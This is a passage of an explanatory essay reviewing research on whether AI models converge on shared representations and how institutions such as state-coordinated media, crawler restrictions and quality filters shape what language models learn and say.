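To compare whole models, Huh and colleagues needed a measure that works even when one model takes images and the other takes text. They used pictures with captions, giving the picture to the vision model and the caption to the language model. For each item i, they found the k items nearest to it in the vision model, A(i), and the k nearest in the language model, B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

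score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items. A score of 1 means that the models always pick the same neighbours.

An invented example uses five captioned photographs of astronomical bodies and k = 2. The vision model groups the bodies by appearance, while the language model is influenced by captions that label Pluto and Ceres as dwarf planets and the others as planets.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
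|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto | Mercury, Ceres | Ceres, Mercury | 2 of 2 |
| Ceres | Mercury, Pluto | Pluto, Mercury | 2 of 2 |
| Mercury | Ceres, Pluto | Jupiter, Saturn | 0 of 2 |
| Jupiter | Saturn, Pluto | Saturn, Mercury | 1 of 2 |
| Saturn | Jupiter, Pluto | Jupiter, Mercury | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.6, only 0.1 above the average for two unrelated models, which is k/(n − 1) = 0.5. That average is high because there are so few items to choose from.

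Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks also resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, meaning they shared, on average, fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this and a perfect score of 1 reflects noise or major differences between the models.

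### Natural abstractions

The Platonic hypothesis leaves largely open which concepts models will share. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth addresses this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but almost none of the detail about their individual positions and speeds affects anything across the room. A short summary, such as temperature and pressure, captures the part that does. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world is like this, and that many kinds of learner will find the same summaries because they need them to predict everything else.

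Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this claim for two agents who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. The paper examines when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's, so that translation between them is possible. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind translation between people from different cultures, as well as between humans and AI.

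Temperature shows how the conditions work. Once you know the temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, you learn nothing more about one part by measuring a distant part. You can also work out the temperature from either part alone. Another agent might never have heard of temperature and instead use a variable M, which also makes the two parts independent once it is known. The temperatures you compute from the two parts always agree, and independent quantities can only be certain to agree if their value is already fixed. M must therefore determine the temperature, whatever else it contains. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

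This is a good reason to expect different learners to share some concepts. However, it requires the agents to agree in their predictions, and models trained on different text may not. The conditions also don't require the shared variable to be physical. If every textbook in a collection follows the IAU, the IAU's definition explains much of what their chapters on Pluto have in common, and a reader could recover that definition from any one of them. An official category may come close to meeting the conditions simply because an institution got everyone to repeat it.

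### Translating between models without paired examples

Some of the most striking evidence for convergence comes from embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Software uses embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. Two models give the same passage quite different lists, and the usual way to translate between the lists is to collect passages that both models have processed.

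Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used no such pairs. They took embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from another. Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate embeddings between the two models' spaces through a common space. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network cannot distinguish. They also trained vec2vec to bring an embedding translated there and back close to where it started, and to preserve similarities between passages.

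They then checked how often a translated embedding was closest to the correct one among 8,192. For translations from IBM's Granite to Google's GTR, this happened 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct embedding ranked about 4,169th on average, no better than chance. Across all the model pairs in this test, accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%. The translation could hardly work unless the models arranged passages in much the same way.

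Still, both sets of passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia-based answers. When Jha and colleagues tried the trained program on hospital records, translations from Granite to a model called GTE matched the right record only 8% of the time, and translations from GTR to a model called E5 matched it 1% of the time. The models may organise medical text differently, or the program may have seen too little of it, and we can't tell which from these results.

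Three of the models, including GTE and E5, were built on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Their embeddings matched one another at least 99% of the time without translation. Networks that start from different random parameters are unlikely to use their coordinates in the same way, so these three probably began from the same or similar parameters. Their similarity would then reflect that shared origin more than the structure of the world. The successful translations between Granite and GTR are better evidence of convergence, because those two models' embeddings had nothing in common before translation.

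### What remains after recalibration

Work published in 2026 has weakened the case for the Platonic hypothesis, mainly by examining how researchers measure similarity between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can look more alike when they are not. Many measures give higher scores to models that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the numbers are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score by chance alone.

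Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image goes with the wrong text, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They take a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or to zero if s is below c. A score of 0.5 looks respectable, but if c is 0.4 it shrinks to about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items, but stayed near 0.85 on the count of shared neighbours. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. The researchers therefore propose a more modest hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge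 on which items are near each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. Counting neighbours is local and ignores distances, while the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on distances. To separate the two, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole collection but still ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that both networks contain. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more.

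Agreement fell sharply when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the models' scores fell to 39% of their previous value for neighbours and 35% for the network. With a requirement ten times stricter, both fell below 6%. So models seem to converge on which things go together, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on exactly how similar those things are.

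*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more damaging problem, which is that vision and language models can appear to agree because they are tested on a small collection. Among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include almost any vehicle, so two models can agree simply because there are no closer matches. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language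 remained stable.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1% of the items, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is fairly coarse. The same objection applies to You and colleagues, who used the same 1,024 items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that measured similarity depends on the comparison data as well as on the models.

The scores may be low partly because captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions raised the scores, and Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer resembled the vision models more closely, although the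 trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. Vision and language models share broad categories, but there is little evidence that they are approaching a single detailed representation of the world.

### A shared world or a shared source

These results are hard to interpret mainly because most models learn from the same sources. Developers of language models collect much of their text from the same public web, and nearly all include Wikipedia. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take and put online. Two models may therefore agree because they learned the same fact about the world or because they were trained on copies of the same page. Koepke and colleagues say that the broad agreement they found is "expected from overlapping internet data".

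Models also learn from one another. The web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and developers often train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Some of the recent models in Koepke and colleagues' comparison had learned their reasoning from other models in this way. Agreement between a model and its teacher, or between two models with the same teacher, adds little evidence that models converge on the structure of the world.

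Models can agree about something that doesn't exist. Capable chatbots agree that Pluto is Mickey Mouse's dog, and they probably represent him near Goofy and Donald Duck. They learned this from many texts, which are consistent because the Walt Disney Company owns the character. Models could converge in the same way on an official view of history that every newspaper in a country repeats.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity between models' internal structures does not show what those structures represent. It suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models converge on whatever generates their observations. For text, that includes the writers and the editors, laws and markets that affect what they write. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect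 them more accurately. Such convergence would make models reflect institutional influence on the text more accurately too.

Comparing images with text reduces the problem, since a photograph of a tree does not depend much on how anyone defines a tree. But the images and captions in the main tests came from Wikipedia, whose editors decided which picture illustrates which subject. The vision models that had also been trained on captions resembled the language models more than the other vision models did.

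Models can also be compared with brains, which were not trained on web text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if models and brains both approach a representation of reality, larger and more broadly trained models should resemble brain activity more. But a resemblance to human brains could also come from the language and culture people share with those who wrote the training text. Studies of monkeys avoid this problem. Yamins and colleagues (2014), cited by Huh and colleagues, found that networks good at recognising objects could also predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. This result is hard to explain by shared text, but it concerns object recognition, not the categories people argue about. For language, a better test would compare models trained on wholly different text.

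### Which concepts the argument covers

Colour is among the best cases for convergence, because representations learned from photographs and from sentences arrange colours in much the same way. Even so, they share only the arrangement, and the boundaries between colours vary by language. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Two models could both place sky blue between white and navy, but only one might group sky blue and navy as a single colour.

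Models should also converge on distance and number, although Huh and colleagues tested only colour. A model that placed Lyon further from Paris than Tokyo is would badly predict train times, air fares and news reports. A model that made mistakes about number would badly predict recipes, invoices and football scores. The people who write these texts have different interests and no common employer, so making all the texts wrong in the same way would take an extraordinary effort.

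The argument is much weaker for nations, crimes and disorders. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing reviewers who asked what image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument requires each observation to identify the event behind it. A photograph of a river does not show whether the river is a border, and a photograph of a man drinking beer does not show whether he is breaking the law. Photographs of gay couples did not change when psychiatrists stopped listing homosexuality as an illness. Huh and colleagues suggest that models can agree here only as far as their sources contain the same information. These categories exist because people recognise them, so a model has to learn them largely from what people say and write.

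Models can still converge on facts about institutions. A model that has read text from many countries can learn that one bans alcohol and another allows it, because laws affect what people write just as surely as physical distances do. But if a user asks whether drinking is a crime without naming a country, the convergence argument gives no reason to expect the same answer from every model. The answer may depend on which country's usage is most common in the training text or which answer the raters preferred.

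## The view that institutions shift models by degrees, and the evidence from state media

Someone who rejects determination and doubts that models converge on everything can still hold that institutions change models, including models they do not own, by measurable amounts. This view makes the weak claim about social structure quantitative. It raises questions such as how many government-written articles it takes to change a model's answers, whether the change appears in every language, and which subjects it affects.

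### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give a reason to expect such effects. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered, and they think it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

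Markets and bureaucracies work by compressing information. A price summarises many facts about production and demand, and a buyer can act on it without knowing any of them. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy because they leave out details that nobody can then recover from them. For example, the price of petrol leaves out the harm from carbon emissions unless a state adds it through a tax. They describe a language model as a lossy summary of its training text, and expect it to be most accurate about the situations the text describes most often.

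If a model in effect summarizes its training text, an institution can affect the model without any contact with the developer. If a government fills the newspapers with its own account of a party congress and keeps other accounts out, a faithful summary of those newspapers will resemble the government's account. The effect should be larger when sources copy one another than when there are many independent sources, because copying can spread a change in one source to the others.

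Farrell and colleagues offer an analogy but no measurements, and their claim that large models have no conception of truth and falsity goes further than the evidence. Researchers have used probes to find truth directions in models, which counts against a simple reading of the claim. But the argument about institutions doesn't depend on the claim, because a summary can contain information about what is true and still lack whatever its sources left out.

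*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov, 2023) was an early test of how much text can shift a model. The researchers continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and Reddit posts from the American left, centre and right. They then gave the models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The models tended to move towards the politics of the added text, though most of the shifts were small. When the researchers trained models to detect hate speech, those with left-leaning text were better at spotting attacks on minorities, and those with right-leaning text were better at spotting attacks on groups such as white people and Christians. So the text affected how the models identified hate speech as well as the opinions they expressed. However, many unconnected people wrote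 this text, and an experiment on institutional influence needs text that researchers can trace to an institution.

### Scripted news in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such text in China, where the central government sends newspapers scripts that both party and commercial papers publish. They combined 530,694 articles that an earlier project had identified as following these scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call all of these articles state-coordinated media. Their *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*, reports six studies that look for the influence of state media first in training data and then in models' answers.

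The first study measured how much of this wording appears in CulturaX, an open collection of training text that its creators made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its Chinese part has nearly 190 million documents. The researchers counted how often each five-word sequence occurs in two documents, which gives two lists of numbers, a and b, and computed

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

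If two pages each contain 100 five-word sequences, none repeated within a page, and share 20 of them, their similarity is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted 0.2 or more as a match. They did so after research assistants compared pairs of documents and judged how similar two had to be before one had probably copied from the other, or both had copied from a third.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread to other pages before it entered the collection. A developer who excluded official sites would still collect most of it.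 State outlets also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge.

Waight and colleagues found that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio somewhat overstates the state's share, because it includes copies of state wording on any site but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia itself. When the researchers searched for copied wording from both sources, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

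Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers in the second study looked for traces of it in what the companies' models can recite. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 typical of the other text. They then asked each model to continue each phrase from its first ten words. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one took changes to less than roughly 40% of its length.

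The five models, versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases from ordinary web text. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the others, so the wording was very probably in the models' training data. The test can't measure how much of it was there, and a model can complete a slogan without representing it as true.

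### Continuing a model's training on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, partly because its original training included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the first by broad topic, year and length. The third was a random sample of CulturaX that excluded the state-coordinated text.

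The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They trained each copy on the same mostly English set of instructions and answers so that it could respond to questions. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

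All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 examples of it, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The comparison with unscripted news is especially useful because both come from the same press and cover similar topics. But the topic groups are broad, so the articles may not report the same events, and part of the gap may reflect what the scripts were about.

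A figure of 80% also doesn't measure how much warmer the answers were. The trained model could have won every comparison even if training had softened only one adjective in each answer. Waight and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o rate each answer by itself, and scripted news again produced the largest rise in the share of answers that reflected well on China. They also published some of the answers. The table summarises the replies to two questions, translated from Chinese, after training on the full 64,000 examples from each set of documents.

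| Added training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, its political system is a hybrid | Yes, but there are problems, and candidates need government approval |
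| General web text | Yes, it is a state led by the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free and the system is multi-party |

The models' answers to the first question differ greatly. On the second, the model trained on general web text gave about as favourable an answer as the one trained on scripted news. The web-text model also called China an autocracy and then said it had free, multi-party elections. These two answers fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence test, which suggests that a single reply from a model this size is poor evidence of a settled view.

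The effect varied with the language of the question. Training on scripted Chinese news also changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These languages share more tokens with simplified Chinese than European languages do. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones. This fits the view that a model draws mostly on text in the language of the question.

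Later training reduced the effect. The gap between the trained models and the original shrank when the researchers translated the instructions and answers into Chinese. A developer's post-training can therefore offset some of what a model picks up from state media, even when the examples are not about politics. The main results also held in Llama 3.1, a newer model, which suggests that they are not specific to Llama 2.

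The most serious limitation is the order of training. Text used late in training tends to affect a model more than text used early, and here the scripted news came near the end, just before the instructions. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed with far more other text. Waight and colleagues accept this limitation and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. It gives no estimate of how far state media has shifted ChatGPT.

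### Favourable answers and changed concepts

These results are mostly about valence, since GPT-4o judged which answer was more favourable to China. Some questions, such as whether Xi is a good leader, are almost entirely evaluative. People usually treat answers to others, such as whether China is an autocracy, as true or false, but even a change in those answers can have several causes.

The model trained on scripted news may have learned to describe China differently while keeping the same concept of democracy, or it may have learned a concept of democracy that includes rule by a single party in the people's name. To test this, one could describe an invented country in which one party approves all the candidates and controls the courts, and ask the model whether that country is a democracy. A model with a changed concept should answer yes, and should give the same answer about real countries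 that fit the description.

Indirect evidence suggests that the added training mainly affected what the model said about China, not its concept of democracy. The full set of 828 questions covered China, Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and many asked whether a country is a democracy, an autocracy or a dictatorship. The training changed answers about the other five countries much less than answers about China. If the model had acquired a much broader concept of democracy, its answers about North Korea should have changed as well. But the result combines many kinds of question, and nobody used a probe to check the model's internal activity, so a smaller change to the concept remains possible.

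### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learn from Chinese state media in the same way as Llama 2, they should be more favourable to China's government when the question is in Chinese. In the fourth study, researchers tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair could be compared in one language without revealing which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer that was more positive about its subject.

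For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, but the results for individual questions partly fell into two groups, one well above 50% and one well below. Some of these other questions were about Russia and North Korea, and a larger comparison by AI judges found that several models were also more favourable to those two governments in Chinese. The same models showed no clear preference when asked about the United States and the United Kingdom. Chinese official media often report sympathetically on Russia and North Korea, so this may be another effect of state influence.

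The larger comparison used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. Within each company, the bigger or newer model showed a wider gap between the languages. For questions about China, the judges preferred the answer to the question asked in Chinese in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Using a model to judge answers from its own family is a weakness, but the estimates changed little when Waight and colleagues corrected them against a sample that people had labelled.

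The fifth study used questions from real users, because questions invented by researchers may be unusually pointed. It took 822 Chinese-language prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 similar questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models were again more favourable in Chinese. The invented questions had also missed how often people ask ChatGPT to write for them. In 46 of the 98 conversations about Chinese politics in a WildChat sample, users asked it to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. In only 29 did they ask for information or an opinion. People may therefore pass on the model's slant in writing they present as their own.

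These two studies establish a difference between languages, but it has other possible causes. People writing in Chinese may be more positive about China than people writing in English, even without government involvement. The sixth study is relevant to this explanation because it covers countries with much freer newspapers.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues needed languages whose text comes mainly from one country. They chose 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Norway, Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. China was not among them. They asked four models about 134 questions on each country, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders.

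The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government, leaders and institutions when asked in its own language. In the countries with the freest press, answers were similar in the two languages or slightly less favourable in the national language. People's fondness for their own country alone should produce the gap in Norwegian as well as in Turkmen, but it doesn't appear in Norwegian. The researchers suggest this is because newspapers competing for readers publish more negative news.

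Waight and colleagues also asked about China and the United States in the 37 languages. They did not find the same pattern, so models are not just more positive in general in the languages of countries with controlled media. The main result held when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and it held for three of the four models when they used Chinese.

The result is still a correlation. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom, and they differ from Norway or Denmark in wealth, education and how much their citizens write online. People who fear punishment for criticising the government may also censor themselves on social media, which would affect the training text even if newspapers had no influence. This would also be institutional influence, but through policing rather than state media.

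### Whether one explanation fits all six

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study alone has other explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that control of the media best explains all six together. They seem to be right about the direction of the effect. The training experiment shows that scripted text can cause favourable answers, the search of CulturaX shows that such text is common in the kind of data developers use, and the comparison across countries counts against the simplest explanation based on national pride.

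The argument is much weaker on the size of the effect. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of a commercial model's training text comes from state media, or how its developers filtered the text and trained the model afterwards. A direct test would be to train two large models from scratch, one with the state-coordinated text and one without, but the researchers say it would be too expensive. Until someone does this, we can't say how much of GPT-4o's preference for the Chinese answers comes from scripts and how much from other differences between Chinese and English text.

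The studies also measured only part of what governments do. Matching documents to scripts finds text a state has added, but not text it has prevented people from writing. A model trained on a press with no criticism of the government might be favourable to it even if no article followed a script. Waight and colleagues say they captured almost none of these indirect effects, so their figure of 1.64% probably understates the state's influence on the Chinese web.

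They propose that an institution should influence models most when it produces a large amount of text on a subject, repeats its main points in consistent wording, and publishes in a language that is rare in training data and belongs largely to one country. A smaller study applied this to public health by examining what models said about vaccination in countries with different official vaccine schedules. The researchers read the results as strong evidence that institutions other than state media can influence models too, especially where the language is exclusive to a country. The influence may well be useful in that case, since a parent in Iceland would want the Icelandic schedule.

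*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, reports that the researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past. The scripts were meant for newspaper readers, and models learned from them because the articles were online when developers collected training text. The researchers expect governments to try in the future, if they are not already.

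### Newer models

Review took almost a year and a half, so the models in the paper were old by the time it appeared. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues therefore used newer models to repeat the tests of memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the comparison across countries.

The page *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, with a panel of six models as judges. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The difference appeared in models from five companies and remained after two years of development.

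Comparing a model's answers in two languages can't detect an influence that is equally strong in both. The Chinese answers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, won only 59% of the comparisons, but its English answers were also strongly favourable, and described China's political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". The low figure therefore doesn't show that state media influenced it less than other models. A second page, *Cross-Model Audit*, instead compares different developers' models within each language, though such differences may result as much from pressure on the developer as from the training text.

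Refusals are another difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in one or both languages, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. A refusal usually rates below a real answer, so the reruns left these questions out to avoid counting refusals as criticism. The original paper had mostly kept them in. But if a model refuses the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may misrepresent its slant.

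According to *Cross-National Audit*, the link with press freedom also persists, though there too refusal rates ranged widely, from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases than older ones. That comparison is less reliable because the newer models received an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment and had room for longer answers. Within each group of models, state phrases and phrases from ordinary web text were tested under the same conditions, and the models still completed the state phrases more often.

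### Moral judgements in nine languages

State media is only one way that institutions might affect how people write in a language. People who deal with corrupt officials for generations may come to write about bribery differently from people who rarely meet one. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models reflect such differences. He asked six models to rate the acceptability of actions on a scale from 1 to 5, in nine languages ranging from Danish to Bengali. Denmark scores very well on an international index of perceived corruption, while Bangladesh scores badly.

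His first study named the institutional issue openly, for example by asking whether it is acceptable to make an informal payment to an official to get a permit. In the 48,128 ratings it collected, the differences between languages were no larger for such cases than for private matters such as deceiving a friend, and they did not follow the differences between the countries' institutions.

Powdthavee suspected that words associated with corruption trigger a standard response that models learn in post-training. His second study therefore added ambiguous versions of the scenarios that described the institutional problem without naming it. For each scenario, he averaged the ratings in each language and measured the spread of the nine averages. The spread was larger for ambiguous scenarios than for private ones (p = 0.007), but the difference between explicit and private scenarios was not significant.

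The evidence that differences between languages fade when the cues become explicit is inconclusive. Powdthavee's preregistered main test, which directly compared ambiguous and explicit scenarios, missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086). The differences were also small. Even in the ambiguous scenario where the languages disagreed most, the standard deviation of their averages was 0.34 points on the five-point scale.

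To test whether institutions were responsible, Powdthavee checked whether pairs of languages that are further apart on indexes of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom also disagree more in their ratings. For ambiguous scenarios the correlation was only 0.158, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.517 when he left out Chinese, but he decided to do this after seeing the data and describes the result as a hypothesis for others to test. Some details also fit the institutional explanation poorly. For example, Hindi was consistently the most permissive language on institutional scenarios, although the index rates Bangladesh as more corrupt than India.

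Powdthavee's explanation for the pattern, if it holds up, is that post-training suppresses a difference from pretraining. A simpler possibility is that the model has to guess whether the official is honest when the scenario is ambiguous, and the language of the question is a reasonable clue. It has less to guess when the scenario makes the institution's failure explicit. A Dane and a Bangladeshi might disagree about a vague story involving a fee, but agree once they learn that the official pocketed it. Running the same scenarios on models before and after post-training would help decide between the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, the differences should shrink under explicit wording even in a model without post-training.

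## Which text reaches a training set

Text can influence a model only if the model's developer can collect it and decides to keep it, and money and rights affect both steps. A newspaper that lives on subscriptions may lose readers when a chatbot repeats its reporting for free, so it has reason to block the programs that collect text or to charge for a licence. A government that runs a news site to persuade people has no such reason, because it gains whenever its text is copied. If enough publishers follow these incentives, a growing share of the text that is easiest to collect will come from those who want developers to use it.

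### Who lets crawlers in

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers should stay away from which parts of the site. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined these files and the terms of service at about 14,000 web domains drawn from three open collections of training text (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). They used archived copies to trace each site's rules from 2016 to April 2024, and counted text as restricted if its site completely barred the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. The restricted share of tokens in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and for news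 sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for the crawlers that gather AI training data, which gave publishers something specific to block. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 4.1% barred Meta's and sites with 1.0% barred Google's search crawler. Publishers presumably tolerate the search crawler because search sends them readers. Since restrictions vary so much by crawler, the combined figures overstate what most developers would lose by obeying them. However, terms of service restricted the use of 45% to 55% of the tokens in the three collections, and most crawlers ignore such terms.

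These findings mainly concern data that developers have not yet collected. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so it can still contain articles from a site that began blocking crawlers in 2024. Longpre and colleagues suggest that collections which respect robots.txt may shift away from news, forums and social media, towards online shops and organisations' websites. A model trained on such a collection would get more of its information about a company from the company itself.

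*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, all drawn from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets for accuracy. Among sites with a robots.txt file, the share that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 60.0% in May 2025 for reputable sites, and from 4.6% to 9.1% for misinformation sites.

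The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear in what they block than in what they request. Some sites refuse to send pages to a crawler, whatever their robots.txt file says. When the researchers' program identified itself as Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused it. When it used another Anthropic crawler's name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites did. The study measured access to data and did not examine training sets, so it does not show how much misinformation any model has learned from.

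It also doesn't establish the motive. Some misinformation sites may lack the staff to keep the file up to date. But 10 of the 14 most popular ones that the researchers could reach placed no limits on AI crawlers, and sites of that size can probably pay for the staff. Many misinformation sites depend on advertising and lose as much as a newspaper does when a chatbot answers in their place. The economic explanation fits state media better, since their income doesn't depend on readers.

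Some collections of training text are chosen by copyright status. In 2025 a group that included the University of Toronto and the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face released the Common Pile. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper about Wikipedia, describes it as eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Text qualifies for a collection like this if its copyright has expired, if copyright never applied, or if its owner gave permission. Such rules can affect what a model learns in unexpected ways. In the United States, books published before 1931 are out of copyright, and most of those that list the planets name eight, because Pluto had not yet been discovered. A model trained on them would give the same number of planets as the IAU, even though the books predate its ruling on Pluto.

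### What a quality filter measures

Much of the web consists of repeated privacy notices, computer code and pornography, so developers have to discard a good deal of what they collect. One common tool is a classifier trained on examples of good text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its model of 2020. It gives each document a score

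P(high quality) = σ(w · x),

where x records which words and short word sequences the document contains, and w is a list of learned weights. The form is the same as that of a probe, applied to words instead of a model's internal activity.

To find the weights, the researchers trained the classifier to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from a reference set of books, Wikipedia articles, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Nobody had to define quality, and the score measures only how much a document resembles the reference set. British and American news organisations supply much of the Reddit-selected part, and 1% of the web domains in that part account for 75% of its documents.

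Gururangan and colleagues then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average, but each effect was small. If homes near one school cost four times as much as homes near another, and the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher, the researchers' regression would predict a difference of about 3 points on a scale of 100. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

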